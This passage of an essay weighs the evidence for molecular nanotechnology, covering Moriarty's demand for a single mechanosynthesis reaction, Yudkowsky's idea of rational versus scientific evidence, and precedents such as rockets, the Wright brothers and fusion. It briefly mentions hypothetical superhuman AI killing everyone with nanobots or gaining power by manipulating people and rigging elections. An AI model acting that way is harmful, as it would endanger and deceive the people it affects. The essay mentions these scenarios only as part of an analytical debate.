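The advocates' machines would mostly operate in dry conditions, however. Jones limited his statement to watery surroundings at about room temperature, and said he could imagine Drexler's designs working in an extremely good vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero. His objection therefore counts most against robots that would travel through the bloodstream. Jones (2008) later predicted in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* that these robots will be "more bio than bot".

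Even a sealed nanofactory has to take in raw materials, and at the nanoscale surfaces stick to almost anything that touches them. Forrest proposed a sorting rotor, a wheel with pockets shaped to bind one kind of molecule. The pockets would carry that molecule from a liquid into the clean interior and leave everything else behind. He agreed that keeping such a system clean was very difficult with the technology of 2005, but thought it would be possible once machines could build with atomic precision. This may be true of a mature nanofactory, but it doesn't explain how anyone would keep the first one clean enough to build another.

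Contamination also affects friction. Hall said that simulated bearings could be well over 99 per cent efficient if designers kept the turning motion from setting off other vibrations, and Forrest cited measurements of very low friction between nested carbon nanotubes. Jones said that, based on simulations, some friction estimates might be too low, but he was more worried about stray molecules. If one got between two moving parts, the rubbing could break its bonds and leave fragments that attacked the parts. The mechanical forces meant to build the product would then be damaging the machine. Simulations seldom show this, because they usually start with perfect, clean surfaces.

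A surface may also change shape without any contamination. Cutting through a crystal leaves the outermost atoms with unused bonds, which raise the surface's energy, so the atoms often shift and pair up in a new pattern, a change called reconstruction. A gear designed as a piece of perfect crystal may therefore not keep its designed shape. Designers of diamondoid parts prevent reconstruction by capping the unused bonds with hydrogen, and Moriarty considered this a good choice. But a tool can add an atom only where the cap has already been removed. Phoenix suggested that if one surface reconstructs, the designer should choose another. In the comments on Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Moriarty asked whether Phoenix realised how few surfaces do not reconstruct.

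Peter Feibelman, a scientist in the Nottingham audience, asked how far anyone could trust the simulations. In his experience, the formulas they use for the forces between atoms were "typically terrible". Hall, a leading advocate, largely agreed, and on this point at least he accepted the critics' standard. He was developing a better set of formulas for diamondoid machines, but said he would not trust his life to it until experiments had confirmed it.

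### One hydrogen atom

Moriarty turned the standard into a specific test. In late 2004, at Phoenix's invitation, he expanded his criticisms into a letter, which led to a long correspondence. He wanted someone to remove one hydrogen atom from a diamond surface with the kind of tool that *Nanosystems* describes. The tool ends in two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond, and the outer one can form one more bond. It binds hydrogen more strongly than diamond does, so in theory it should pull the atom off when it comes close enough. Moriarty (2005) wrote in *Nanotechnology* that nobody had yet done this and that no research programme existed to develop such reactions.

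He was strict about what would count. Experimenters had already removed hydrogen atoms from surfaces with electric fields, and Forrest told the Nottingham audience that an experiment of 1999, in which a microscope tip used current to carry a molecule to an iron atom, had proved positional assembly. In the comments on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, the Soft Machines post that released the letters, Moriarty ruled out field-driven reactions and bare microscope tips. The proposed machines would depend on a known tool that reacts because of where it is. Positioning a molecule by other means shows impressive control but leaves that idea untested. (Later experimenters did perform mechanical steps of this general kind.)

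The letters also covered Freitas's proposal to make a first tool by growing a tiny diamond pyramid around a tool molecule to serve as its handle. Moriarty doubted that the diamond would grow in that shape. Freitas's second method was to press a broken microscope tip onto the molecule until they bonded, but he admitted that this gave poor control over the molecule's position and stiffness. In simulations, one tool meant to place two carbon atoms at a time succeeded in about one attempt in five, so ten correct placements in a row would happen about once in ten million tries.

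Moriarty also found a real fat fingers problem. One drawing in *Nanosystems* shows two tools approaching at right angles, one to bond to a carbon atom and the other to pull off the hydrogen atom attached to it. Actual tips are rounded, and he argued that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would collide before both could reach their targets. A reader called Hal replied that the drawing shows a mature technology, so the shape of present-day tips is irrelevant. Moriarty answered that the physics of surfaces limits the shape of any tip, however advanced the tools that make it. Moriarty's objection is better than Smalley's because it concerns a particular reaction, and a designer could answer it by showing a stable tip that is thin enough.

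Drexler's general reply was that Moriarty was asking for a moon rock before anyone had built the rocket. The comparison would be fair if the reaction belonged only to the last stage of the plan, but Moriarty pointed out that *Nanosystems* suggests reactions at a microscope tip as a possible first stage, and Freitas and Merkle wanted to start there.

Success with one atom would not have satisfied Moriarty either. Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week* lists the steps of a useful cycle as uncapping a chosen point, fetching a building block, carrying it there, bonding it, and capping the surface again if necessary. Moriarty's own version had seven steps and required the operator to put down one tool and pick up another. He thought it was far beyond any laboratory's ability at the time, and said that even one complete cycle, in a carefully chosen material, would not "open the flood gates" to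 molecular manufacturing.

Jones and Moriarty complained that whenever they questioned a reaction, advocates answered, in effect, "if x doesn't work, we'll try y". Changing a design is reasonable, but every discarded reaction or surface shortens the list of things the finished machine could make. In *Engines of Creation*, under the heading "Universal Assemblers", Drexler had promised machines that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. By 2004, he was calling the universal assembler a straw man when critics attacked it. A narrower claim is easier to defend, but a machine that could make only a few stiff hydrocarbons would fall short of what Drexler first promised. Moriarty made the same distinction in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014). He thought atom-by-atom manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow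 set of materials, with silicon more promising than diamond.

### The same demand made of artificial intelligence

AI researchers had faced a similar demand thirty years earlier, although they already had working programs. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but he thought the work meant to connect them, especially on general-purpose robots, had fallen far short of what had been promised.

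Lighthill blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion. Many programs of the time solved problems by trying sequences of moves, and the number of sequences multiplies with every move added. With 30 choices at each turn, there are about 24 million sequences of five moves and 590 trillion sequences of ten. A computer a thousand times as fast would look only two moves further ahead. A program could therefore do well with a few toy blocks on a table and fail in a warehouse. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and had put much of their effort into reducing the search needed.

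The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a related complaint in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which he wrote for the RAND Corporation. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found early success with simple cases followed by disappointment with harder ones. In 1954, for example, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. One of the project's leaders predicted a practical system in three to five years, but no such system appeared. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared such forecasts to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. Moriarty's warning about the flood gates rests on the same reasoning.

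Later systems resolved many of these complaints. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mostly by very fast search. Go has roughly 250 choices at each turn, too many for that approach. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from millions of positions which moves were worth examining, so it searched only a tiny share of the possibilities. The combinatorial explosion remains, but programs can often avoid it by learning which possibilities to examine. Learned systems have also made translation and image recognition routine. Lighthill's complaint about general-purpose robots has been resolved less fully.

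Dreyfus had argued that nobody could write down human skill as a set of explicit rules. The programs that succeeded where the early ones failed mostly learned from examples, so he was a better judge of the methods of the 1960s than of whether computers could eventually do the tasks. This history also gives some support to the reply that Jones and Moriarty disliked. AI researchers tried x, it didn't work, and eventually y did, but it took decades and they had to give up much of the original approach. Jones expected something like this in nanotechnology. He thought researchers who followed the science would probably arrive somewhere useful, but not where they had set out to go.

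### Who has to prove what, and who pays

Smalley and Moriarty took on different burdens of proof. Smalley said that assemblers would never exist, so he had to show that every design must fail, and he did not. Moriarty said only that nobody had shown they would work, so he needed to point to just one necessary step that no one had performed. Advocates often answered him as though he had made Smalley's claim. They also pointed to the lack of published refutations, but Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive critique. Drexler repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review, which was reasonable and would have served both sides better than the letters did.

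The more careful critics accepted some evidence short of a running nanofactory. A standard that required one would be useless, because it could not distinguish a promising design from a hopeless one until everyone already knew the answer. On Soft Machines, a reader asked Jones whether a simulated diamondoid gearbox, working at room temperature inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side, would convince him that designers could overcome thermal noise. He said that was just the sort of thing he had in mind. Moriarty thought the manufacture of some materials was probably feasible in principle, even before anyone had built a three-dimensional object atom by atom. These critics wanted experiments mainly on the chemistry of tips and surfaces, where the calculations were least reliable.

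Funding is a harder problem for this view, because researchers in an unproven field need money to run the experiments that could prove it. After Lighthill's report, the British government cut support for AI at most universities, and large-scale funding did not return until the Alvey programme of 1983. British researchers had fewer chances to show whether Lighthill was wrong. In the United States, the Foresight Institute complained that the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme worth billions of dollars, had given nothing directly to molecular manufacturing. Drexler wanted a coordinated engineering project because he did not think separate scientific studies would lead to a factory. A funder who shared Moriarty's doubts would have had little reason to pay for such a project while the first reaction was still untried.

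Testing a single reaction costs far less than testing a factory, and the result is informative whether the reaction works or fails. Moriarty had said he would attempt the experiment if somebody gave him a plausible mechanism, and after the letters he and Freitas agreed to continue as collaborators. Moriarty then got a grant. By the time of the interview that IEEE Spectrum reports, the work on diamond was going badly and the work on silicon somewhat better. Moriarty still did not believe the method could be scaled up to make large objects from any material.

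## The view that belief can be reasonable before it is scientific

Yudkowsky wrote *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* for the blog Overcoming Bias in August 2007. He sympathised with Drexler about the physics but agreed with the critics that nobody should yet call the nanofactory a scientific belief. Holding both positions required a standard that a belief can meet before anyone has tested it, and he had just described one in a companion essay, *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007).

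### Scientific, legal and rational evidence

Suppose a police commissioner tells a friend in confidence that a certain man runs the city's organised crime. The friend would be foolish to insult the man, but no court would convict the man on the commissioner's word alone. Yudkowsky explains that if courts accepted a commissioner's word, they might convict many real criminals at first, but the power would corrupt the police and more and more prisoners would be innocent. Courts therefore admit only certain kinds of evidence, such as what a witness personally saw.

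The commissioner's remark is still rational evidence, which Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, in *Rational Evidence*, define as any observation that is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, or less likely. Its strength is the ratio of those two probabilities. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*, Bayes' theorem gives:

odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before *E* × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false)

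If the friend had put the chance that the man was a crime boss at one in a thousand, and the remark is 200 times as likely to be made about a crime boss as about an innocent man, the probability rises to about 17 per cent. That is far too low to justify sending him to prison, but high enough to justify being polite to him.

Yudkowsky reserves "scientific" for generalisations that anyone can test again without trusting an authority. He mentioned, for example, that he was wearing white socks as he wrote. His readers could reasonably believe him, and he could have testified to it in court, but none of them could run an experiment to check. The existence of Alexander the Great doesn't qualify either, because historians depend on writers such as Plutarch. Before 18 September 2007, even the prediction that the Sun would rise that day was only an extrapolation from science. He argues that nobody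 would have a reason to run an experiment if its result already counted as scientific knowledge.

Yudkowsky presents these standards as practical choices, like the 5 per cent threshold that many journals use for statistical significance. Legal standards do vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* calls the concept "neither static nor universal" and gives medieval trial by ordeal as an example. But legal scholars might not accept all of Yudkowsky's account, since using probability theory to analyse trial evidence is a minority view among them, according to the same encyclopedia's *Legal Probabilism* (2021).

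Under his definition, a company that built a nanofactory in secret would prove to itself that nanofactories are possible, but outsiders would have only the company's word, which is the same kind of evidence as the commissioner's. The same goes for a company's report on an AI system that nobody else can test.

### Why "no one has seen one" is a weak argument

Yudkowsky argued against the claim that molecular nanotechnology is pseudoscience because nobody has ever seen a nanofactory. He compared it with a rule that seemed to hold until the Wright brothers, that all flying machines crash. This is a surface generalisation, which sums up past cases without explaining them. A quantitative theory of aerodynamics calculates the forces on a wing from its shape and speed. It can explain why each earlier machine crashed, and can also predict that an untried machine with different wings will fly. Yudkowsky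 therefore trusts the theory over the generalisation where the two conflict.

The formula for odds leads to a similar conclusion. Nobody in 2007 would have seen a nanofactory if nanofactories are impossible, or if they are possible but need tools that were still decades away. The fact that nobody had seen one therefore barely changes the odds that they are possible.

Yudkowsky imagined Drexler going further and arguing that anyone who says a real molecular gear would behave differently from a simulated one must either know of a flaw in the simulation or be inventing new physics. But a critic can easily argue that the simulation is flawed. One commenter replied that simulations of moving molecules are known to be inaccurate, and that a researcher can get almost any result by choosing the formulas for the forces between atoms. Researchers normally adjust these formulas to match measurements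 of a real material, but the commenter could not think of a suitable material for molecular gears. Feibelman had made much the same complaint at Nottingham, and Hall had largely agreed with him.

Nobody had calculated the construction and behaviour of a whole nanofactory atom by atom, so the case for one rested on what Yudkowsky called "qualitative, abstract reasoning" from known science. Such reasoning sometimes goes wrong, and he did not claim that the nanofactory was as certain as the physics behind it. He concluded that belief in the nanofactory will become scientific only when somebody builds one. In his view, anyone who declares nanomachines impossible "on a whim" is being irrational, much like someone who announces for no reason that the Sun will not rise tomorrow. He made an exception for critics who use known physics to look for a flaw. By this standard Smalley was mistaken rather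 than irrational, since he argued from chemistry.

The comparison with the sunrise overstates the case for the nanofactory. Astronomers' models have correctly predicted every sunrise for centuries, but nobody has been able to check the reasoning about nanofactories against a real one. Both predictions may be the best available extrapolation from current science, but the sunrise is nearly certain, while the nanofactory prediction might have no better than an even chance of being right. Yudkowsky called the nanofactory a "best guess" but did not say how likely he thought it was to be right.

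### Objections from his readers

One commenter insisted that the burden of proof lies with the person making the claim. This alone does little to weaken Yudkowsky's position, because he had already conceded that the nanofactory was not yet science. The commenter's more serious demand was that extrapolations follow "curves already established experimentally". The example was a long paper by the physicists Kip Thorne and Vladimir Braginsky on LIGO, an observatory for detecting gravitational waves. Experimenters can plot how a detector's performance changes as they improve it, extend the line, and work out where some other effect will halt the improvement. LIGO had detected nothing by 2007 but made its first detection in 2015, so people who had trusted the extrapolation were right to do so.

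Drexler's formula for the wobble of a tip passes this test, but mechanosynthesis had no comparable series of measurements, such as one showing how the error rate falls as a tool becomes stiffer. The scaling laws for language models, published thirteen years after the essay, are the kind of curves the commenter wanted.

The same commenter listed warning signs about Drexler, including that he had no university post and that his doctorate was thirty years old. He had in fact received it in 1991, and neither point is relevant to the chemistry.

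Another commenter searched Google for "nanotech is pseudoscience" and found no matches. The commenter had heard many specific scientific criticisms of nanotechnology, but none as crude as the one in the essay, and worried that Yudkowsky was discrediting good critics by associating them with a "made-up, straw man attack". The complaint is fair where Smalley, Jones and Moriarty are concerned, since all three gave technical reasons. But the commenter who mentioned LIGO did make the accusation in the same discussion, calling Drexler's arguments "pseudoscientific speculation" before allowing that they might be scientific speculation. That commenter objected to the lack of measured curves, not to the fact that no one had seen a nanofactory.

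Other readers objected to the argument over the word "scientific". One asked whether Yudkowsky's definition would exclude a paper about a single supernova, which nobody can repeat. He answered that the data are evidence for generalisations about supernovae, but the observation itself is a historical truth. Another reader thought that asking whether something is scientific "mostly obscures the key issues". That seems right for an individual deciding what to believe. If two people agree that nobody has built a nanofactory and that there is a 30 per cent chance somebody could, they have only a label left to argue about. The label is more useful to journals and textbooks, which need a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's private judgement.

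### Stuart's three questions

A commenter called Stuart suggested judging an unbuilt machine by asking whether something similar already exists, whether anyone understands how it works, and whether present technology can approach the unbuilt machine without new concepts. He applied these questions to nanotechnology and to three moments in the history of flight, and added a remark about AI.

| Technology and date | Does something like it exist? | Do we understand it? | Can present tools approach it? |
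|---|---|---|---|
| Space flight, 1950 | No | Nothing to understand | Yes, rockets |
| Heavier-than-air flight, 1900 | Yes, birds | Yes | Yes, gliders |
| Heavier-than-air flight, 1200 | Yes, birds | No | No |
| Drexler's nanotechnology, 2007 | Yes, enzymes | Partly | Probably |
| AI, 2007 | Yes, human intelligence | Hardly at all | No |

Stuart compared the state of nanotechnology to that of flight in 1900. He expected something like it in the foreseeable future, though not exactly what Drexler had described. He thought AI needed new ideas, so he compared it to flight in 1200.

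His own table suggests that the last question matters most. Space flight had no natural example in 1950, yet the first satellite was in orbit seven years later, whereas flight in 1200 had the example of birds and was about seven centuries away. The last question is also the hardest to answer at the time, because nobody can be sure whether a missing idea is necessary until somebody succeeds without it.

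Stuart later changed his mind about AI. When another reader asked him in 2012 whether he still agreed with his 2007 comment, he said he agreed less. His own opinion had hardly changed, but he gave some weight to the people who disagreed with him. By 2020 he no longer agreed even with that answer, because his research had made him more optimistic about understanding and creating intelligence. Nineteen years after he ranked nanotechnology above AI, nobody has built a nanofactory, whereas AI programs that hold conversations and write software are in everyday use. This doesn't settle whether either technology is fully possible, but it shows that a thoughtful person can answer three sensible questions and still rank two technologies in the wrong order.

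### Putting numbers on a reasonable belief

In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky argued that science requires only that scientists accept a clear experimental result when they see one, whereas probability theory requires an exact degree of belief. He gave the example of breast cancer screening. Suppose 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a false positive for 10 per cent of women without cancer. Of 10,000 women screened, 80 with cancer and 990 without it will test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.5 per cent chance of having cancer, and a doctor who is much more or much less confident than that is mistaken.

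A similar sum for the nanofactory shows how hard it is to be right about a long plan. Suppose that building one takes five steps:

1. A tool places its atoms reliably.
2. Operators can reload the tool.
3. The tool can finish a whole stiff part.
4. Such parts can make up a machine that builds more parts.
5. The machine keeps itself clean.

If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all five will work is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If each step has a 95 per cent chance, that chance is about 77 per cent. Someone who is fairly confident about every step should therefore still expect the plan to fail. Two people who read the same papers and disagree only slightly about each one might reach opposite conclusions about whether the plan will succeed.

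The combined probability also depends on how the author divides up the plan. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent, and a sceptic can make almost any project look hopeless by listing more steps without raising the chance of each. Advocates can reply that a plan may have alternatives. With three independent routes, each having a 33 per cent chance, the probability that at least one will succeed is about 70 per cent. But the routes to a nanofactory are not independent, since all of them need a tool that places atoms reliably. If that shared step has an 80 per cent chance, and each route still has a 33 per cent chance overall, the probability that at least one will succeed drops to 64 per cent. It could never exceed 80 per cent, however many routes the advocates added.

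In cancer screening, doctors get the percentages by counting patients, but forecasters have no nanofactories to count. They might look at how often similar projects have succeeded, but the result depends on which projects count as similar. Physical calculations give precise figures only for what the model includes. Calculating that a tip of a certain stiffness will stray too far about one time in a million is of little use if there is a 5 per cent chance that the tip's chemistry doesn't work at all.

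Forecasters' records are another guide. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He reported then that Drexler's rough figure, as of 1995, was 2015. Both men were forecasting a date rather than judging what is possible, but their misses are a reason to be cautious about their sense of how easy the steps would be.

An estimate of 33 per cent based on so little evidence is a summary of somebody's opinions. Making the estimate can still be useful, because the person has to say which steps look doubtful, and an experimenter can then try one of them.

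### Dissent on the same forums

Some of the most persistent demands for evidence came from people who read and wrote for the same websites as Yudkowsky. In 2010 Alexander Kruel, who was donating to the Singularity Institute, asked on LessWrong whether he should believe its claims about superhuman AI. He could follow many of the arguments but could not tell whether they had any foundation, and he compared them to "a castle in the air". No outside body had reviewed the work. He wanted to see the variables and data behind the institute's probability estimates, and he asked why people such as Drexler and Minsky did not seem to share its alarm.

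The discussion ran to more than 600 comments. Yudkowsky told Kruel to read his earlier essays. Another participant asked whether each step in Yudkowsky's long chains of reasoning was certain enough to make the whole chain nearly certain. Yudkowsky answered that his main claims were short, and that the long arguments only dealt with other people's mistakes. For example, he thought expecting fast artificial minds required no special argument, because most possible ones would not happen to run at human speed. This answer avoids compounding the uncertainty of many steps, but it treats artificial minds as if engineers picked them at random from all possible minds. The claim depends on which kinds engineers are likely to build.

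Others offered Kruel examples of working programs. One commenter pointed out that the chess program Rybka had a rating of 3265, while Garry Kasparov's highest was 2851. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Rybka would score about 92 per cent against Kasparov at his best. Kruel said this commenter had come much closer than the others to giving him evidence, but he did not think success at chess showed much about an intelligence that could overpower people in general. His request was reasonable, because an organisation that asks for donations based on a probability should be able to say where the probability comes from, even if the answer is mostly judgement.

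The LessWrong contributor who thought that nanotechnology damaged the case for AI safety also had technical doubts about it. Moving single atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and the quantum equations rapidly become harder to solve as particles are added. The contributor compared building with molecules to assembling a Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. That describes ordinary chemistry better than mechanosynthesis, which aims to put molecules in chosen positions. The contributor's stronger argument was that a superhuman AI could gain power by manipulating people or rigging elections, so a warning about it doesn't need to mention nanotechnology. At least one reader who replied agreed.

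*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, published in September 2023 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the evidence in more detail. Yudkowsky had described an AI that kills everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", and titotal could find no use of the phrase before a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. The nearest real research was the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle. As far as titotal could tell, everything on its publication list was theoretical or computational, and Moriarty's was the only experimental group involved. The collaboration had planned to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

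Titotal examined one of the collaboration's papers, on a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. According to the paper's own calculations, two such tools would fuse if their tips met, and a tip could tear hydrogen atoms from a neighbouring tool. An operator could avoid both problems by keeping the tools apart, but a nanofactory would need enormous numbers of them working close together. A later paper claimed that the tool released its carbon atoms every time in a better simulation. Titotal found this surprising, because the atoms would have had less energy on the tool.

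Titotal called the research "fairly dead" but defended it as an honest attempt at a hard problem and thought the charge of pseudoscience unfair. Titotal guessed that, at the current rate of work, nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all. The post predates the mechanosynthesis experiments of 2026, so it describes the laboratory work as it stood in 2023.

Yudkowsky replied below the post that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. Titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new name did not distinguish the proposed machines from living cells. The change also makes the claim harder to test, because a chemist who could check whether a particular tool will build diamond has no way to check a machine made of unspecified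 strong materials.

Another commenter put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible at about 80 per cent. Titotal put it between zero and 10 per cent, because a single unworkable step would rule it out. The commenter also offered 50 per cent, as a wild guess, for the chance that a million superintelligent AIs could build some kind of nanofactory within a few years, and suggested that titotal was guessing too. Both were reasoning in the way that Yudkowsky recommends, yet their estimates for the diamondoid nanofactory differed by a factor of at least eight. More argument is unlikely to close that gap, but an experiment on one of the disputed steps, such as whether two tools can work side by side without fusing, could narrow it.

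## How earlier disputed technologies came to be accepted

People on every side of this dispute appeal to history. Drexler often cites spaceflight, Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers, and Dreyfus collected the disappointments of early AI, each choosing examples that suited his argument. A fairer test is to examine several disputed technologies, including a failure, and establish for each what people had calculated, what someone then demonstrated, who saw it, and when the doubts ended.

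### Rockets

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of spaceflight based on this equation:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its mass with full and empty tanks. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Kerosene burning in liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket would have to weigh 23 times as much full as empty. Its tanks, engines and cargo could make up only about 4 per cent of the weight at launch. Dropping empty tanks on the way up lowers the required ratio of full to empty mass. If two stages each supply half the speed, each needs a ratio of only 4.8.

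Few people outside Russia read Tsiolkovsky. The American physicist Robert Goddard derived the equation independently and fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber to check that they would work without air. He had already reported the results when a *New York Times* editorial mocked him in January 1920, wrongly claiming that a rocket needs something to push against. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

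Later doubters mostly questioned the engineering and the cost. Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called talk of space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and radio amateurs around the world heard its signal. In the rival United States, two physicists at Johns Hopkins University worked out its orbit from the changing pitch of that signal. Nobody could seriously doubt orbital flight after that, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

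Spaceflight is a good precedent for exploratory engineering, since Tsiolkovsky's 1903 rocket equation was right and engineers still use it. But the first satellite was not launched until 54 years later, and engineers could not learn from the equation how to keep a combustion chamber from melting. Drexler's formula for the wobble of a tip is also right, but engineers cannot learn from it how to build the tip.

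### The Wright brothers

Engineers in 1900 calculated the lift of a wing as

*L* = *k S V*² *C*

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* is its speed through the air, and *C* depends on its shape and angle. The accepted value of the constant *k* was 0.005, a figure that went back to the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. Wilbur and Orville Wright trusted the published figures, and their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected. They built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wings, and concluded from their measurements that *k* was about 0.0033. Yudkowsky used the aeroplane to argue that a quantitative theory deserves more trust than a record of crashes. In 1901, however, the theory contained a constant that was too high by half, and the brothers found this out only by experiment.

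In October 1903 another *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might be one to ten million years away. The Wrights flew 69 days later. Their longest flight that day covered 852 feet (260 metres), and five local people watched. By October 1905 Wilbur could stay up for 39 minutes over a field in Ohio. The brothers then stopped flying for more than two years because they feared that rivals would copy the machine before they could sell it.

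Outsiders had little evidence that the Wright brothers had flown except the brothers' word and a few witnesses. *Scientific American* was openly sceptical in January 1906. Ernest Archdeacon, a French lawyer who had helped to fund a prize for the first circular flight of a kilometre, was openly sceptical too. Henri Farman won that prize in January 1908, more than three years after Wilbur had flown a full circle in Ohio.

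Most of the doubt ended on 8 August 1908 at a racecourse near Le Mans. Wilbur flew for less than two minutes, far less than he had flown in 1905, but the spectators included Archdeacon and the aircraft builder Louis Blériot. They knew how badly European machines turned, and they saw this one bank and circle under full control. The United States Army had set its own terms, including carrying two people for an hour. Orville met them in July 1909, after a crash the year before had killed his passenger.

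The sceptics of 1906 were wrong about the aeroplane but not unreasonable. The Wrights were in much the same position as a company that had secretly built a nanofactory.

### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, which was to fire particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. After reading about the speech, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a different method, in which one neutron would set off a reaction that released two, but he knew of no element that would do this. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium, and within months other physicists had shown that the splitting released extra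 neutrons.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of pure uranium-235. Estimates for ordinary uranium had run to tonnes. The true figure for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, roughly eighty times their result. They were wrong mainly because they had to guess how readily a neutron splits the nucleus. Their conclusion still held because an aircraft can also carry 50 kilograms. They had this margin for error by luck, whereas Drexler builds wide margins into his designs to survive such errors.

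The British and American governments committed to large projects based on such calculations before anyone had produced a chain reaction. In Yudkowsky's terms, they acted on a belief that was rational but not yet scientific. During the war, waiting for proof could have done more harm than acting on a mistaken calculation.

Enrico Fermi's team proved that a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. A reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is above 1. At 0.99 it halves every 69 generations and dies out. The team measured the neutrons as they stacked layers of graphite and uranium, and Fermi used the trend to predict the layer at which *k* would reach 1. The finished pile, Chicago Pile-1, reached about 1.0006, enough to double the reaction in roughly 1,150 generations.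 Fermi shut it down after a few minutes at half a watt.

The reaction produced only half a watt, barely enough to light a torch bulb, but nobody in the room could doubt that it sustained itself. A few dozen people were present, including an engineer from DuPont, the company that was to build the full-scale reactors. The public learned of the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

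### Cold fusion and laser fusion

In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and palladium is a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said the jar gave off more heat than chemistry could explain.

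According to known physics, two deuterium nuclei release a neutron about half the time when they fuse, so each watt of fusion heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons reported millions of times fewer. Most other laboratories that tried to reproduce the heat they reported failed. The science writer Philip Ball recalls that cold fusion was discredited within months and became a standard example of "pathological science".

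Thirty years later, Google funded a programme at several institutions to test the cold fusion claim rigorously, in case it had been rejected too soon. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that the programme found no evidence of the effect. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) noted that nobody else had produced reproducible evidence either. The team did learn something about metals packed with hydrogen.

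The question for laser fusion was whether a laboratory could get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered to the target. Fusion itself was already known to power the Sun and hydrogen bombs. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) reports the first shot to do this, on 5 December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility in California. The lasers put 2.05 megajoules into a small metal cylinder, whose walls turned the light into X-rays. The X-rays crushed a carbon capsule two millimetres across, and the fuel inside released 3.1 megajoules. The ratio of the two energies, called the target gain, was 1.5. Years earlier, the National Academy of Sciences had defined ignition as a gain above 1.

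*Observations and properties of the first laboratory fusion experiment* gives the yield as 3.1 ± 0.16 megajoules. This exceeds the laser energy by more than six times the stated uncertainty, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference. The team measured the neutrons with a magnetic spectrometer and with pieces of zirconium that the neutrons made radioactive. A separate estimate from the X-rays given off by the reheated cylinder agreed.

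Simulations of fusion ignition had a mixed record. They had predicted that the facility would achieve ignition by 2012, but it fell far short. In August 2021 a shot reached a gain of 0.72, and five attempts to repeat it did worse because the results were very sensitive to tiny flaws in the capsules and small variations in the laser pulses. For the 2022 shot, the researchers used a model they had corrected against earlier shots. It predicted an average yield of about 2.5 megajoules, fairly close to the result. Feibelman's distrust of untested simulations would have been justified in 2012, but less so ten years later, after measurements had improved the simulations.

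The gain counts only the laser light that reached the target. Firing the lasers took roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, about a hundred times the energy the fusion released. The experiment therefore settled whether controlled laser fusion could pass break-even at the target, but a power station would need a far higher gain, repeated many times a minute, at an affordable price.

### Google's quantum computer

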